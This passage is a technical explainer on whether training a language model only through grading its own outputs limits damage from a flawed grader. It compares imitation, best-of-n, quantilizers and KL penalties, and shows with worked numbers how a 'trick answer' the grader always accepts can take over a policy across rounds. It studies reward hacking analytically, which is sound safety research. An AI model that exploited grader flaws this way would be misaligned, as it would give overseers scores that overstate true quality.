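# Does rewarding only a model's own outputs limit the damage from a flawed grader?

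## Two ways to learn from an overseer who is sometimes wrong

A large language model first learns to predict text from a large corpus. Its developers then adjust its behaviour in a second stage, called post-training, which requires an overseer to judge which answers are good. The overseer may be a person, a program that compares answers with a key, or another model.

An overseer can train a model as a teacher or as a grader. A teacher writes answers that the model learns to reproduce, while a grader scores answers the model has written itself. Every overseer is sometimes wrong, and there is a natural argument that this makes grading safer. A grader can only make the model's own answers more or less likely, which should limit the harm from its mistakes. The same restriction means that a grader can't teach the model a right answer the model never produces, even when the overseer knows it.

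In reinforcement learning, the policy is the probability distribution over possible outputs that a model defines for each prompt. The term is also used loosely for the model itself. A candidate is an output sampled from the policy for grading.

### Three training methods

In imitation, the teacher writes a response to each prompt. Training then raises the probability that the policy assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) of that response, given the tokens before it. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, call this supervised fine-tuning, or sequence-level distillation when the teacher is another model.

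Li and Liu (2026) point out in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that minimising the usual fine-tuning loss is equivalent to minimising the forward KL divergence between the teacher's distribution and the policy's. A KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are by averaging the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. The forward version weights that average by the teacher's probabilities, so an answer that the teacher gives often and the policy almost never gives adds a lot to the divergence. The divergence is zero only when the policy matches the teacher's whole distribution, including its mistakes.

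Grading comes in several forms. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes rejection-sampling fine-tuning in three steps: sample n candidates per prompt, keep those with the highest reward, and fine-tune the policy on them. The last step uses the same loss as imitation and differs only in that the policy wrote the text. Best-of-n also samples n candidates, but it returns the one with the highest score and doesn't change the policy's parameters.

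Policy-gradient methods also use the rejected candidates, lowering their probability while raising that of the accepted ones. A widely used variant, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), scores each candidate by subtracting the mean reward of the group sampled for the same prompt from the candidate's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If the grader accepts one candidate out of four, that candidate gets a positive score and the other three each get a negative score a third as large. If the grader accepts all four or none, every score is zero and the group contributes no gradient, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, their survey of 58 studies of faulty graders. Plain filtering can be a fair stand-in for these more elaborate algorithms. Starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model, Xiong and colleagues got an average of 56.3% on three mathematics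 benchmarks with GRPO and 56.1% with a refined version of rejection sampling.

On-policy distillation lies between imitation and grading. The policy, called the student, writes a response. A teacher model then computes its own probability for each token in that response, and the update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at every position. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* explains the appeal by comparing ways to learn chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing whole games without a coach and hearing only who won, imitation is like watching a grandmaster play from positions a novice will rarely reach, and on-policy distillation is more like having somebody rate each of your own moves. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan et al., 2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models whose developers have adopted the method.

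On-policy distillation usually minimises reverse KL, which weights the comparison between student and teacher by the student's probabilities. It penalises the student for favouring tokens to which the teacher gives low probability, but barely penalises it for almost never picking a token that the teacher favours. The correction can therefore be rather uninformative. Song and Zheng (2026) observe in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that when the update scores only the token the student sampled, suppressing a bad choice does not identify a good replacement.

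Who writes the training text is a separate choice from which direction of KL divergence compares student with teacher, though people often confuse the two. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, varied them independently. The best average accuracy across three reasoning tasks was 72% when the student wrote the text and 73% when the teacher did, while the KL direction made a clearer difference. So saying that a model trains on its own outputs doesn't fully describe the restriction, because an overseer can still push hard towards tokens the student never chose if the loss weights them by the teacher's probabilities.

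### The claim under test

The strongest form of the claim is that a wrong teacher can teach the policy a mistake it would never have made, while a wrong grader can only promote a mistake that is already there. On this view, grading is just on-support reweighting, meaning that it only changes the probabilities of outputs the policy already produces. Thinking Machines Lab comes close to saying this in a side note, which says that fine-tuning with forward KL "adds support for new tokens" and that reverse-KL methods then work within the support the student starts with. nrehiew's *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* similarly contrasts fine-tuning, which pulls a model towards an external dataset, with reinforcement learning, which changes the model only through behaviour sampled from the current policy.

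The half of the claim about teachers is easy to confirm. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, trained teacher models to close a list one item too early in about 20% of their outputs. The student models initially made this error at most once in 808 samples. After fine-tuning on the teachers' text, they made it in roughly 19 to 23% of outputs. Reverse-KL on-policy distillation from the same teachers raised the rate by less than 0.05 percentage points over 42 training steps. Forward-KL on-policy distillation raised it by 13 to 23 points, even though the students wrote all of the text.

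The half about graders rests on a result from Armandpour and colleagues. A model gives each possible token a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. They show that reward-based training and reverse-KL distillation both change a token's logit, on average, by an amount of the form p × (f − f̄). Here p is the policy's current probability for the token, f is how good the training signal makes the token look, and f̄ is the policy's average of f over all tokens. When p is tiny, the average change is tiny too, even if f is large. They conclude that a teacher working through reverse KL has "limited ability to inject entirely new continuations in a single step". Training takes many steps, so small changes could still add up.

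### What counts as already there

The support of a distribution is the set of outputs with a probability above zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that a language model's standard output layer gives every token a positive probability, so every finite string that the generation rules permit is in the support. Every mistake is therefore "already there", as is every correct proof. Under this literal definition, even a teacher adds nothing to the support, and the claim has no content.

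Effective support is the set of outputs likely enough to appear within a given training budget. If an output has probability s, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent samples is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. An output with a probability of one in 10,000 has a 1% chance of appearing in 100 samples and a 63% chance of appearing in 10,000. A grader can only score the outputs that appear. Li and Liu, who use the term "accessible support", add that some behaviours are hard to reach because they need a chain of unlikely intermediate steps, so taking more samples helps less than one would hope.

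Li and colleagues found a fairly sharp threshold of this kind. With one pair of Qwen3 models, reverse-KL distillation spread the early-closing error within 42 steps when the student already made it in 0.11% of samples, but not when the student made it in 0.05%. The threshold was different for another pair. Their simplified calculation shows why rarity matters. For an error that the teacher makes 20% of the time and the student 0.07% of the time, the initial push per visit is about 0.008 under reverse KL and 0.4 under forward KL, in units of the learning rate. They acknowledge that the calculation predicts the direction of the effect better than its speed. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) derives the same vanishing push and describes the result as local and limited to a finite budget, so the student might still learn the token eventually or through other contexts.

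Apart from sampling luck, all of a model's outputs depend on the same parameters, so changing the probability of a common output can also change that of a rare one. Li and colleagues constructed such a case with a student that often ran past the end of the list. Reverse-KL distillation from the flawed teacher eliminated the overrun but also introduced the early closing. Distillation from a teacher without the flaw eliminated the overrun just as completely, without introducing early closing. The claim that feedback on a model's own outputs can only promote what is already there is therefore an approximation, even if "already there" refers to effective rather than literal support.

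### Kinds of grading error

A false positive is a wrong candidate that the grader accepts, and a false negative is a correct one that it rejects. What triggers each error matters more than how often it occurs.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines a grader's error as random if its probability depends on nothing about the prompt or the answer except whether the answer is right. A grader that flips a randomly chosen tenth of its verdicts makes random errors. A systematic error depends on some other property of the prompt or the answer. For example, a string-matching checker that rejects "0.5" because its key has "1/2" makes a systematic false negative. The paper's arithmetic experiments introduced systematic false positives by having the grader accept any answer that contained a chosen word, such as "python".

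Gupta and Joshi single out the exploitable error, a systematic false positive whose trigger the policy can produce often enough for training to reinforce it. Exploitability therefore depends on both the grader and the policy. A grader that approves any answer written in Latin verse is harmless when the policy never writes Latin verse, but it may become harmful if training moves the policy toward writing it.

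Youden's J summarises a grader fairly well when its errors are random. J is the rate at which the grader accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. This equals the average gap in reward between right and wrong answers, so a positive J means the reward favours right answers on average. J can mislead badly if the errors are systematic, because a grader with a high J may still give full marks every time to one particular wrong answer. Egashira and colleagues stress that the acceptance rates also change during training, because the policy learns to produce or avoid whatever triggers the errors.

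### Four meanings of bounded damage

People who say grading "bounds the damage" may mean any of four quantities, and a limit on one doesn't necessarily limit the others.

Mathematical results usually cap the density ratio, which is the probability of a particular harmful output after training divided by its probability before. Such a cap is reassuring about outputs that start out very rare, though less so at scale. If an output goes from one in a million to one in 10,000, it is still rare, but a service that answers ten million prompts a day will produce it about a thousand times each day.

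Experiments more often measure the loss of true reward. Egashira and colleagues distinguish the verifier reward, which the actual grader gives and training maximises, from the oracle reward, which a perfect grader would have given to the same outputs. The damage is how much lower the oracle reward is than in a run trained with a perfect grader. This loss can be large even if no single output becomes common, because thousands of different wrong answers can each become slightly more likely.

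Studies of distillation examine what share of the overseer's errors the policy inherits. Li and colleagues measure "transmission", the rise in the student's error rate over its starting point, which one can compare with the teacher's own error rate. Low transmission is a good result only if the student learned something else from the teacher, because a student that learned nothing would have a transmission of zero.

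Any limit on the damage may weaken with more training. When Li and colleagues extended reverse-KL distillation from 42 steps to 210, three of eight Qwen3 runs learned to make the early-closing error as often as the teacher. They call this "a delay, not a block". This fits the theory, because forward and reverse KL both reach zero only when the student matches the teacher exactly.

### One round of filtering, in numbers

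Suppose a model answers a type of question correctly 30% of the time, and a grader accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Of 1,000 answers, 300 are right and 700 are wrong. The grader accepts 270 right answers and 140 wrong ones, 410 in all, so 65.9% of the accepted answers are right. A policy that learned to reproduce the accepted answers exactly would improve its accuracy from 30% to 65.9% in one round.

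Drawing more samples does not raise accuracy above that figure. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an exact formula for a system that draws n candidates and returns one of the accepted ones at random. With this model and grader, the system returns a right answer 27% of the time when n is 1, because the grader often rejects the only candidate, which the formula counts as a failure. The rate rises to 57.9% when n is 4 and 65.5% when n is 10, but never exceeds 65.9%.

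Perfectly imitating a teacher who is right 70% of the time gives 70%, which is slightly better than one round of filtering. Filtering would have done better with a second round, or if the model had started at 35% instead of 30%, in which case one round would have given 70.8%. If the model had started at 1%, one round would have given only 4.3%, while imitation would still have given 70%.

The two policies also make different mistakes. The imitator copies the teacher's wrong answers, which make up 30% of its outputs and may include some that the model would never have produced. The filtered policy gives only wrong answers that the model already produced, and if the grader's errors are random, each is about half as likely as before. If the errors are systematic, a particular mistake can become more common. For example, the grader might always accept one wrong answer that makes up 14% of the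 candidates and reject every other wrong answer. Its error rates would be the same as before and the filtered policy would still be right 65.9% of the time, but that one wrong answer would make up 34% of the policy's outputs.

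## What one round of selection can and cannot change

A biased grader makes the wrong answers it overrates more common, and several selection methods put an exact limit on how much more common they can get. The limit holds however bad the grader is, because it comes from how the method picks among candidates. But it limits only probability, and a flawed grader can do a lot of harm without exceeding it.

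### Hard caps on probability

Best-of-n can only return an output that appears among its n candidates. An output with starting probability p appears with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is never more than n × p. Selection can therefore multiply an output's probability by at most n, which means the density ratio is at most n. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses this bound in part of its analysis. An output that starts at 0.1% can rise to 1.6% when n is 16, to 9.5% when n is 100 and to 63% when n is 1,000. These figures assume the worst possible grader, one that gives the output the top score every time.

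The same formula covers a group of outputs if p is their combined probability, but it is less reassuring when the group is all the wrong answers. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a grader prefers any wrong answer to any right one. Best-of-16 then returns a right answer only when all 16 candidates are right, so accuracy falls from 90% to 18.5%. This happens even though no single output becomes more than 16 times as likely.

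Jessica Taylor proposed a gentler kind of selection in a 2016 paper on "quantilizers". A quantilizer ranks the starting policy's outputs by score and returns a random one from the top fraction q. Outputs in that fraction become 1/q times as likely and the rest are never returned, so the density ratio is at most 1/q.

This also limits expected harm. Suppose each output does zero or more harm. Expected harm is each output's probability times its harm, summed over all outputs. If no probability grows by more than a factor of 1/q, neither does the sum. According to the summary in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), choosing from the top 10% causes at most 10 times as much harm on average as following the starting policy, and choosing from the top 1% causes at most 100 times as much. The bound holds even if nobody knows which outputs are harmful, and it covers every kind of harm, including kinds that the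 grader's designers never considered.

No other method achieves a higher average score with the same guarantee. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) explains why. If a method makes some output more than 1/q times as likely as it was before selection, the guarantee fails, because all of the hidden harm might lie in that output. Among the methods that respect this cap, a quantilizer gets the highest average score because it gives the best-scoring outputs as much probability as the cap allows until no probability is left.

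Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, calculated how much this helps when the reward is false in a few places. Their agent moves between states, each of which has a true reward and an observed reward between 0 and 1. They first proved that no method works without some assumption about the errors. For example, suppose a robot gets full reward for standing in the shower because water short-circuits its sensor. The robot can't tell from its rewards alone whether the false reward is the one for showering or the one for baking cakes.

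They then assumed that false rewards are scarce, that good states are plentiful, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. With 1,000 states, one of which has a false reward, an agent that maximises observed reward may settle in the false state and earn no true reward. A quantilizing agent picks at random among the states with an observed reward of at least 0.968. By assumption there are at least about 32 of these, so the chance of landing in the false state is no more than about 3%. The agent's average true reward is then at least 0.968 × 0.968, or about 0.94, so it loses at most about 6% of the available reward.

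Randomness alone doesn't give this protection. In another of their examples, almost every action leads to the false state. An agent that randomises over actions spends nearly all its time there, even if it favours actions with higher estimated value. The quantilizing agent randomises over states and ends up in the false one only half the time. A language model has a similar problem if its starting policy already puts a lot of probability on outputs the grader overrates, because drawing at random from the top fraction would then return those outputs often. MIRI warns that a quantilizer depends strongly on the distribution it draws from.

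### A penalty in place of a cap

Developers who train language models with reinforcement learning commonly use a softer restraint. They subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the policy moves away from where it started. The penalty is the KL divergence of the trained policy from the starting policy, averaged over the trained policy's own outputs and multiplied by a number β that sets the penalty's strength.

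The best policy under such a penalty has a simple form. Let π₀ be the starting policy, π the trained policy and r(y) the score of output y. Training maximises the average, over outputs y drawn from π, of

r(y) − β × log(π(y) / π₀(y)).

Since r(y) equals β × log(exp(r(y)/β)), the two terms combine into

−β × log(π(y) / (π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β))).

Let Z be the sum of π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs. Dividing by Z gives a proper probability distribution:

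π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Training then maximises β × log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. Z does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is π* itself. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the starting policy as a prior belief and the exponentiated score as the evidence that updates it.

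If scores run from 0 to 1, Z is at least 1, so no output can become more than exp(1/β) times as likely. This cap rises very quickly as the penalty weakens, from 2.7 when β is 1 to about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

Suppose one bad output has a starting probability of 0.1% and scores 1, while everything else scores 0. With β at 1, the bad output's weight is 0.001 × 2.718 and the weight of everything else is 0.999, so the bad output's probability rises to 0.27%. With β at 0.1, its weight is 0.001 × 22,026, or about 22, and its probability rises to 95.7%. The table compares these results with those of the other methods.

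| Selection method | Most that any output's probability can multiply | Where the bad output ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 16 | 16 | 1.6% |
| Best of 100 | 100 | 9.5% |
| Random choice from the top 10% | 10 | 1% |
| Random choice from the top 1% | 100 | 10% |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.2 | 148 | 12.9% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 22,026 | 95.7% |

The KL penalty is so permissive because it grows only with the logarithm of an output's rarity. Making a one-in-1,000 output certain adds log(1,000), or 6.9, to the divergence. At β = 0.1 the resulting penalty is 0.69, which is less than the one point the output adds to the score. The penalty for a one-in-a-million output is twice as large, so at the same β the output's probability reaches only 2.2%, but halving β to 0.05 raises it above 99%. The value of β also means little by itself, since multiplying every score by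 ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

These figures describe the best policy under the penalty, and training that stops early may not get there.

### When a small average error is expensive

A more accurate grader would not necessarily prevent this, because the grader in the table is already very accurate by a common measure. If every output is truly worth 0, the grader's mean squared error over the starting policy's outputs is only 0.001.

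Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how much true reward can be lost by selecting with such a grader. They compare the selected outputs with those of some better policy and call the shortfall in true reward "regret". Their result depends on the grader's average squared error, written ε², and on a coverage coefficient C. C is the ratio of the better policy's probability for an output to the starting policy's, averaged over the better policy's outputs. A large C means poor coverage. If the better policy gives only right answers, in the same proportions as the starting policy does, C is one divided by the starting policy's accuracy, so a starting policy that is right 1% of the time has a C of 100.

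The paper proves that for any method that samples from the starting policy and looks at the scores, there are cases where the regret is at least a quarter of √(C × ε²). With ε² at 0.001 and C at 100, this is about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. With C at 1,000, it is 0.25. More computation doesn't help, because the missing information is about outputs the starting policy rarely produces. A grader can be badly wrong about those without much effect on its average error. If good answers become ten times rarer, the grader's squared error has to fall to a tenth to keep the same bound. This is a worst case, and the paper notes that squared error may not be the tightest way to measure a grader's quality.

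Best-of-n can do worse than this. Drawing more candidates makes it more likely that a good one is among them, and this part of the regret shrinks roughly as C/n. But a larger n also makes it more likely that the selected output is one the grader overrates. The average error on the selected outputs is at most √(average density ratio × ε²), and since the density ratio never exceeds n, this is at most √(n × ε²). If ε² is 0.001, this limit reaches 1, the whole scale, when n is 1,000.

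The best compromise leaves a regret of roughly the cube root of C × ε², while the lower bound is roughly the square root of the same quantity. If C × ε² is 0.001, these are about 0.1 and 0.03, ignoring constants and logarithms. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can't close this gap in general. It can if C would stay small even when defined by the largest ratio instead of the average, which is the case for tasks where an answer is simply right or wrong.

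The proposed remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared change in the density ratio. The best policy then multiplies each output's starting probability by (r(y) − λ)/β, or by zero if the score is below the threshold λ. Above the threshold, the weight grows linearly with the score instead of exponentially. In the example above, with β at 0.1, the bad output's probability would be 1.1% instead of 95.7%, although the same β isn't equally strict under both penalties because they measure distance differently.

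The algorithm draws a batch of candidates, estimates λ from their scores, and accepts each candidate with probability proportional to its weight. Its regret matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, and the guarantee doesn't weaken as the batch grows. However, the ideal β depends on C and ε, which developers may not know.

Huang and colleagues tested the remedy on school mathematics problems, using 8,192 candidates per question from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. With the smallest of four reward models, a poor grader, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to Phi-3-Mini's unaided answers, while the remedy raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, a better grader, the remedy had no advantage over best-of-n, raising accuracy by 12.4% compared with 13.1%.

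Sriraman and Block dispute that best-of-n is suboptimal by the measures that matter. They point out that best-of-n uses only the ranking of candidates, so doubling every score changes the grader's squared error but not which output is selected. They instead measure the grader's error by how often it is wrong about which of two outputs is better. They measure the result by its win rate, which is how often the selected output beats one from the starting policy. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any method can be, up to a logarithmic factor.

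Too large an n still leads to over-selection. The part of their bound that comes from grading error is roughly n times the rate of disagreement, so a grader that gets 10% of pairs wrong has no useful guarantee beyond n = 10. To prevent over-selection, Sriraman and Block suggest drawing a large number of candidates and returning a random one from the top 1/M, for a fixed M. This is a quantilizer with q = 1/M. It takes only a few lines of code for a language model, although the GreaterWrong forum entry *Quantilization* describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. If M is 10, the grader ranks the selected output above one from the starting policy 95% of the time, and drawing more candidates never pushes the density ratio above about 10.

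Win rate is a reasonable measure of everyday quality, but it leaves out how bad a loss is. A disastrous answer and a slightly clumsy one each count as one loss. Sriraman and Block say explicitly that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a small loss of true reward, so their defence of best-of-n doesn't address what Huang and colleagues say about the amount of damage.

### Errors with heavy tails

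So far the scores have had a maximum. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study graders whose errors can be arbitrarily large. They write an output's score as its true value plus an error, and ask how often the starting policy produces outputs with huge errors. The error distribution is light-tailed if the chance of an error above t falls at least as fast as some exponential in t, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly than any exponential.

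If scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can provably reach any average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy, by very occasionally producing outputs with enormous scores. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. A policy that spends 1% of its outputs on scores above 10,000 adds at least about 100 to its average, with a KL divergence of about 0.2. Spending 0.01% of its outputs on scores above a million also adds about 100, with a KL divergence of only about 0.003. The divergence falls because the policy needs fewer of these outputs, while the logarithm of their rarity grows slowly. If the chance of a score above t were exp(−t), the first of these policies would have a KL divergence of about 100.

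If the true values are light-tailed and the enormous scores come from grading errors, almost none of this extra score reflects true value. This result is called "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The name slightly overstates the theorem, which shows that true value ends up no better than the starting policy's, so the training was wasted but not necessarily harmful.

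The trick relies on huge density ratios. In the first example, outputs with a combined probability of one in a trillion become ten billion times as likely, which best-of-n or a quantilizer would not allow at any ordinary setting. But hard selection has a related problem. Kwa and colleagues also studied choosing at random among outputs whose score exceeds a threshold, which amounts to a quantilizer whose q shrinks as the threshold rises. If the errors are independent of true value and have sufficiently heavier tails, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value of the chosen outputs back to its level before selection, because the highest scores come almost entirely from error.

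By contrast, they also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then loosening the KL penalty raises true value without limit. So the practical question is whether real graders make errors of this kind.

Researchers measured the scores of two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, Starling's scores looked roughly normal, which is light-tailed. On random strings of tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked roughly normal, while Starling's were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for strings that Starling overrates. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add more than 13 to the KL divergence, and it would add less than 0.03 to the average score. Neither grader seems to give the enormous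 scores for a small increase in KL divergence that the theorem needs, though the search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings.

This is a good reply to the heavy-tail argument, but it doesn't make a KL penalty safe. A grader with a maximum score can't cause catastrophic Goodhart in this sense, yet the grader in the table never gave more than 1 and the bad output reached 95.7%. The reassuring theorem also requires errors to be independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that they are in practice. In their example, the grader scores very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes large, light-tailed errors on mediocre ones, overrating them as often as it underrates them. The highest scores then go to overrated mediocre answers, and strong selection brings no improvement.

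*Best-of-Tails* (2026) bases a selection method on this distinction. The method estimates how heavy the tail of the scores is for each prompt, then selects more aggressively for high scores when the tail is light and more cautiously when it is heavy. The paper reports better results than with fixed selection rules on mathematics, multiple-choice reasoning and human-preference tests.

### When the starting policy is only a guess about people

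All of these bounds are relative to the starting policy, so they are only as reassuring as that policy. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this is a serious weakness when the starting policy is a predictive model of people. Even if those people would never do some terrible thing, a sample of their behaviour isn't enough to rule it out, so the model gives it a small probability, which reinforcement learning can then amplify.

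Training a model to predict a trusted person keeps the person's behavior close to the model, but a policy that is also close to the model can still be far from the person. Suppose the person never takes a certain action, and a good predictive model gives that action a probability of one in 1,000. A policy that copies the model exactly has a KL penalty of zero, but its divergence from the person is infinite because it sometimes takes that action.

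Their main theorem concerns an idealised predictor that assigns weight to every computable explanation of the behaviour it has seen, with more weight on shorter programs. For any program that describes how people act, there is a longer one that acts identically until some event first happens, then maximises the reward from that point on. The two programs make the same predictions before the event, so no amount of data from that period can distinguish them. The original gets more weight only because it is shorter. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the difference in length is small, and so is the total KL penalty for behaving like the longer program.

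The penalty is incurred only once and doesn't grow with the number of actions the policy later takes. More training data helps very little, because it only makes events that have never happened before more complicated to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

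The theorem shows that a bad policy exists within a small KL budget, but not that training will find it. It also assumes a predictor that nobody can build, and the researchers say today's systems are too weak to show the failure exactly as they describe it. They did use reinforcement learning to fine-tune a language model, with a KL penalty towards Mixtral, an open-weight model. Mixtral tended not to give simple behaviours very low probabilities, and the trained policy exploited this, with results they describe as bad but not catastrophic. They would prefer a starting policy that asks for help when it is uncertain what a person would do. In theory this avoids the problem, but the ideal version requires too much computation for them to test.

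### Rare outputs with very large costs

A cap on the density ratio limits how much selection can multiply the risk of an output, but the resulting risk also depends on the starting risk, which nobody knows for the worst outputs. Suppose the starting policy produces some disastrous output once in a trillion answers. Over a billion answers, the chance that it ever appears is 0.1%. If best-of-1,000 selects every answer and the grader scores the disastrous output highest, its rate rises to about one in a billion. That increase is within the bound of 1,000, yet the chance that the output appears at least once in a billion answers is now 63%.

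Testing can't settle this beforehand. If a million test answers contain no disaster, a developer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about three in a million. Rates of one in a trillion and one in ten million would both usually pass this test, but a cap of 1,000 has very different consequences for the two.

The bound on expected harm is similarly limited. If the starting policy's expected harm is tiny, 100 times as much may still be acceptable. But if one output in a billion does $10 billion of damage, the expected damage is already $10 per output, and choosing from the top 1% could raise it to $1,000.

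Large benefits can also hide large harms in a policy's average. Suppose the starting policy has two rare outputs, each with a probability of one in a million, one worth plus a million and the other minus a million. They cancel out, so the policy looks harmless on average. If a quantilizer chooses from the top 10%, and a flawed grader places the harmful output in that group but not the beneficial one, the average falls to minus ten. Carey concludes that when hidden harms and hidden benefits can both be unlimited, a quantilizer can guarantee a limit on the loss only by imitating the starting policy exactly, which here means not using the grader.

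## What happens when selection is repeated

A cap on the density ratio limits how much more likely an output can become in one round of selection. Training usually runs for many rounds, each starting from the policy the previous round produced, so the caps multiply. If each round can make an output at most 16 times as likely, two rounds can make it up to 256 times as likely.

### How the caps compound

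Suppose developers train a policy to reproduce its own best-of-n outputs exactly, then apply best-of-n to the new policy with the same grader. Each candidate in the second round is already the best of n draws from the original policy, so the winner is the best of n² draws. After k rounds, the policy is the same as after a single round of best-of-nᵏ. If a bad output has an initial probability of 0.1% and always gets the top score, best-of-16 raises its probability to 1.6% in the first round, 22.6% in the second and 98.3% in the third.

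Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, built a training method on this identity. It trains a policy towards the best-of-n distribution of a reference policy, replaces the reference with the improved policy, and repeats. In a summarisation test, single-round runs with n at 4, 8 and 16 levelled off, while repeated runs with n at only 2 or 4 kept gaining reward and moving away from the starting policy. Sessa and colleagues see not having to choose a large n in advance as an advantage, but they also warn that too large an n eventually over-optimises the reward model. Repeated rounds with a small n can add up to a large one, since ten rounds of best-of-2 amount to best-of-1,024. Google DeepMind used a version of the method, with best-of-2 and a slowly moving reference, to fine-tune its Gemma 1.1 models.

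Repeated quantilization compounds in the same way, since the top 10% of the top 10% is the top 1%. With a KL penalty, the effect compounds only if each round measures divergence from the latest policy. Each round then multiplies an output's probability by exp(r/β) before rescaling, so k rounds at β give the same policy as one round at β/k. Ten rounds with β at 1, a seemingly strict penalty, would raise the bad output's probability to 95.7%. If the penalty always refers to the original policy, the optimal policy stays the same however long training runs.

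Something similar can happen without explicit reinforcement learning. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied image generators retrained on the pictures users picked from several the generator offered. In their model, a user sees K samples and picks one with probability proportional to exp(reward). When K is very large, t rounds of retraining on the picks are equivalent to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty whose coefficient is β = 1/t.

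They also show that continuing to mix in data from the original distribution stops the compounding. Suppose a share c of each round's training data is selected, the rest comes from the original policy, and selection can multiply a probability by at most M. The density ratio relative to the original policy then never exceeds (1 − c)/(1 − cM), if c is less than 1/M. If 5% of the data comes from best-of-16, the cap is 4.75 for any number of rounds, and the bad output stays below 0.5%. The drawback is that good outputs can't become more than 4.75 times as likely either.

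### A trick answer over many rounds

The compounding matters most when a grader makes different kinds of mistakes. In the earlier example, the model answers correctly 30% of the time, and the grader accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If 2% of the model's answers are wrong but use a trick the grader always accepts, and the grader accepts each of the other wrong answers (68% of the total) with probability 17.65%, the overall false-positive rate is still 20%. In each round, the model learns to reproduce the accepted answers exactly.

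| Rounds completed | Right answers | Trick answers | Other wrong answers | Share of wrong answers the grader accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 2.0% | 68.0% | 20% |
| 1 | 65.9% | 4.9% | 29.3% | 29% |
| 2 | 85.5% | 7.0% | 7.5% | 58% |
| 3 | 90.2% | 8.2% | 1.5% | 87% |
| 4 | 90.5% | 9.2% | 0.3% | 97% |
| 10 | 83.9% | 16.1% | about 0 | about 100% |
| 26 | 49.2% | 50.8% | about 0 | about 100% |
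| 50 | 7.2% | 92.8% | about 0 | about 100% |

Accuracy peaks after four rounds and falls below half after 26. The early rounds mostly remove ordinary wrong answers, which the grader usually rejects. Once those are gone, the trick gradually displaces right answers, because the grader always accepts the trick but accepts right answers only 90% of the time. If the grader had accepted every wrong answer with the same 20% probability, accuracy would have reached 99.4% after four rounds and kept rising.

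A developer who looked only at the first three rounds couldn't easily tell these two graders apart by whether accuracy was improving. The acceptance rate doesn't help later on, because it keeps rising towards 100% as more of the outputs use the trick.

Trick answers take over only because the grader sometimes rejects right answers. If it accepted all of them, right answers and trick answers would stay in their original ratio of 15 to 1, and accuracy would settle at 93.75%. If the grader instead always rejected the same tenth of the right answers, such as those in an unusual format, and always accepted the rest, that tenth would disappear in the first round. The remaining right answers would then be accepted as often as trick answers, and accuracy would settle at 93.1%. Random false negatives therefore do more damage here in the long run than systematic ones, because every right answer risks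 rejection in every round.

Making the trick rarer postpones the damage. A trick that starts a thousand times rarer, at one answer in 50,000, takes about 66 more rounds to overtake the right answers. It may also disappear by chance. At that starting rate, a round of 10,000 answers has an 82% chance of containing no example of the trick, and a policy that reproduced the accepted answers exactly would then never produce it again. In real training the trick could return, because a model still gives some probability to an answer missing from one batch.

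### An equation for the direction of training

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a general rule for whether repeated grading improves a policy or ruins it. They study GRPO and assume random errors. Let p be the probability that the policy gives a wrong answer to some prompt. In the simplest version, with one right and one wrong answer, p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)².

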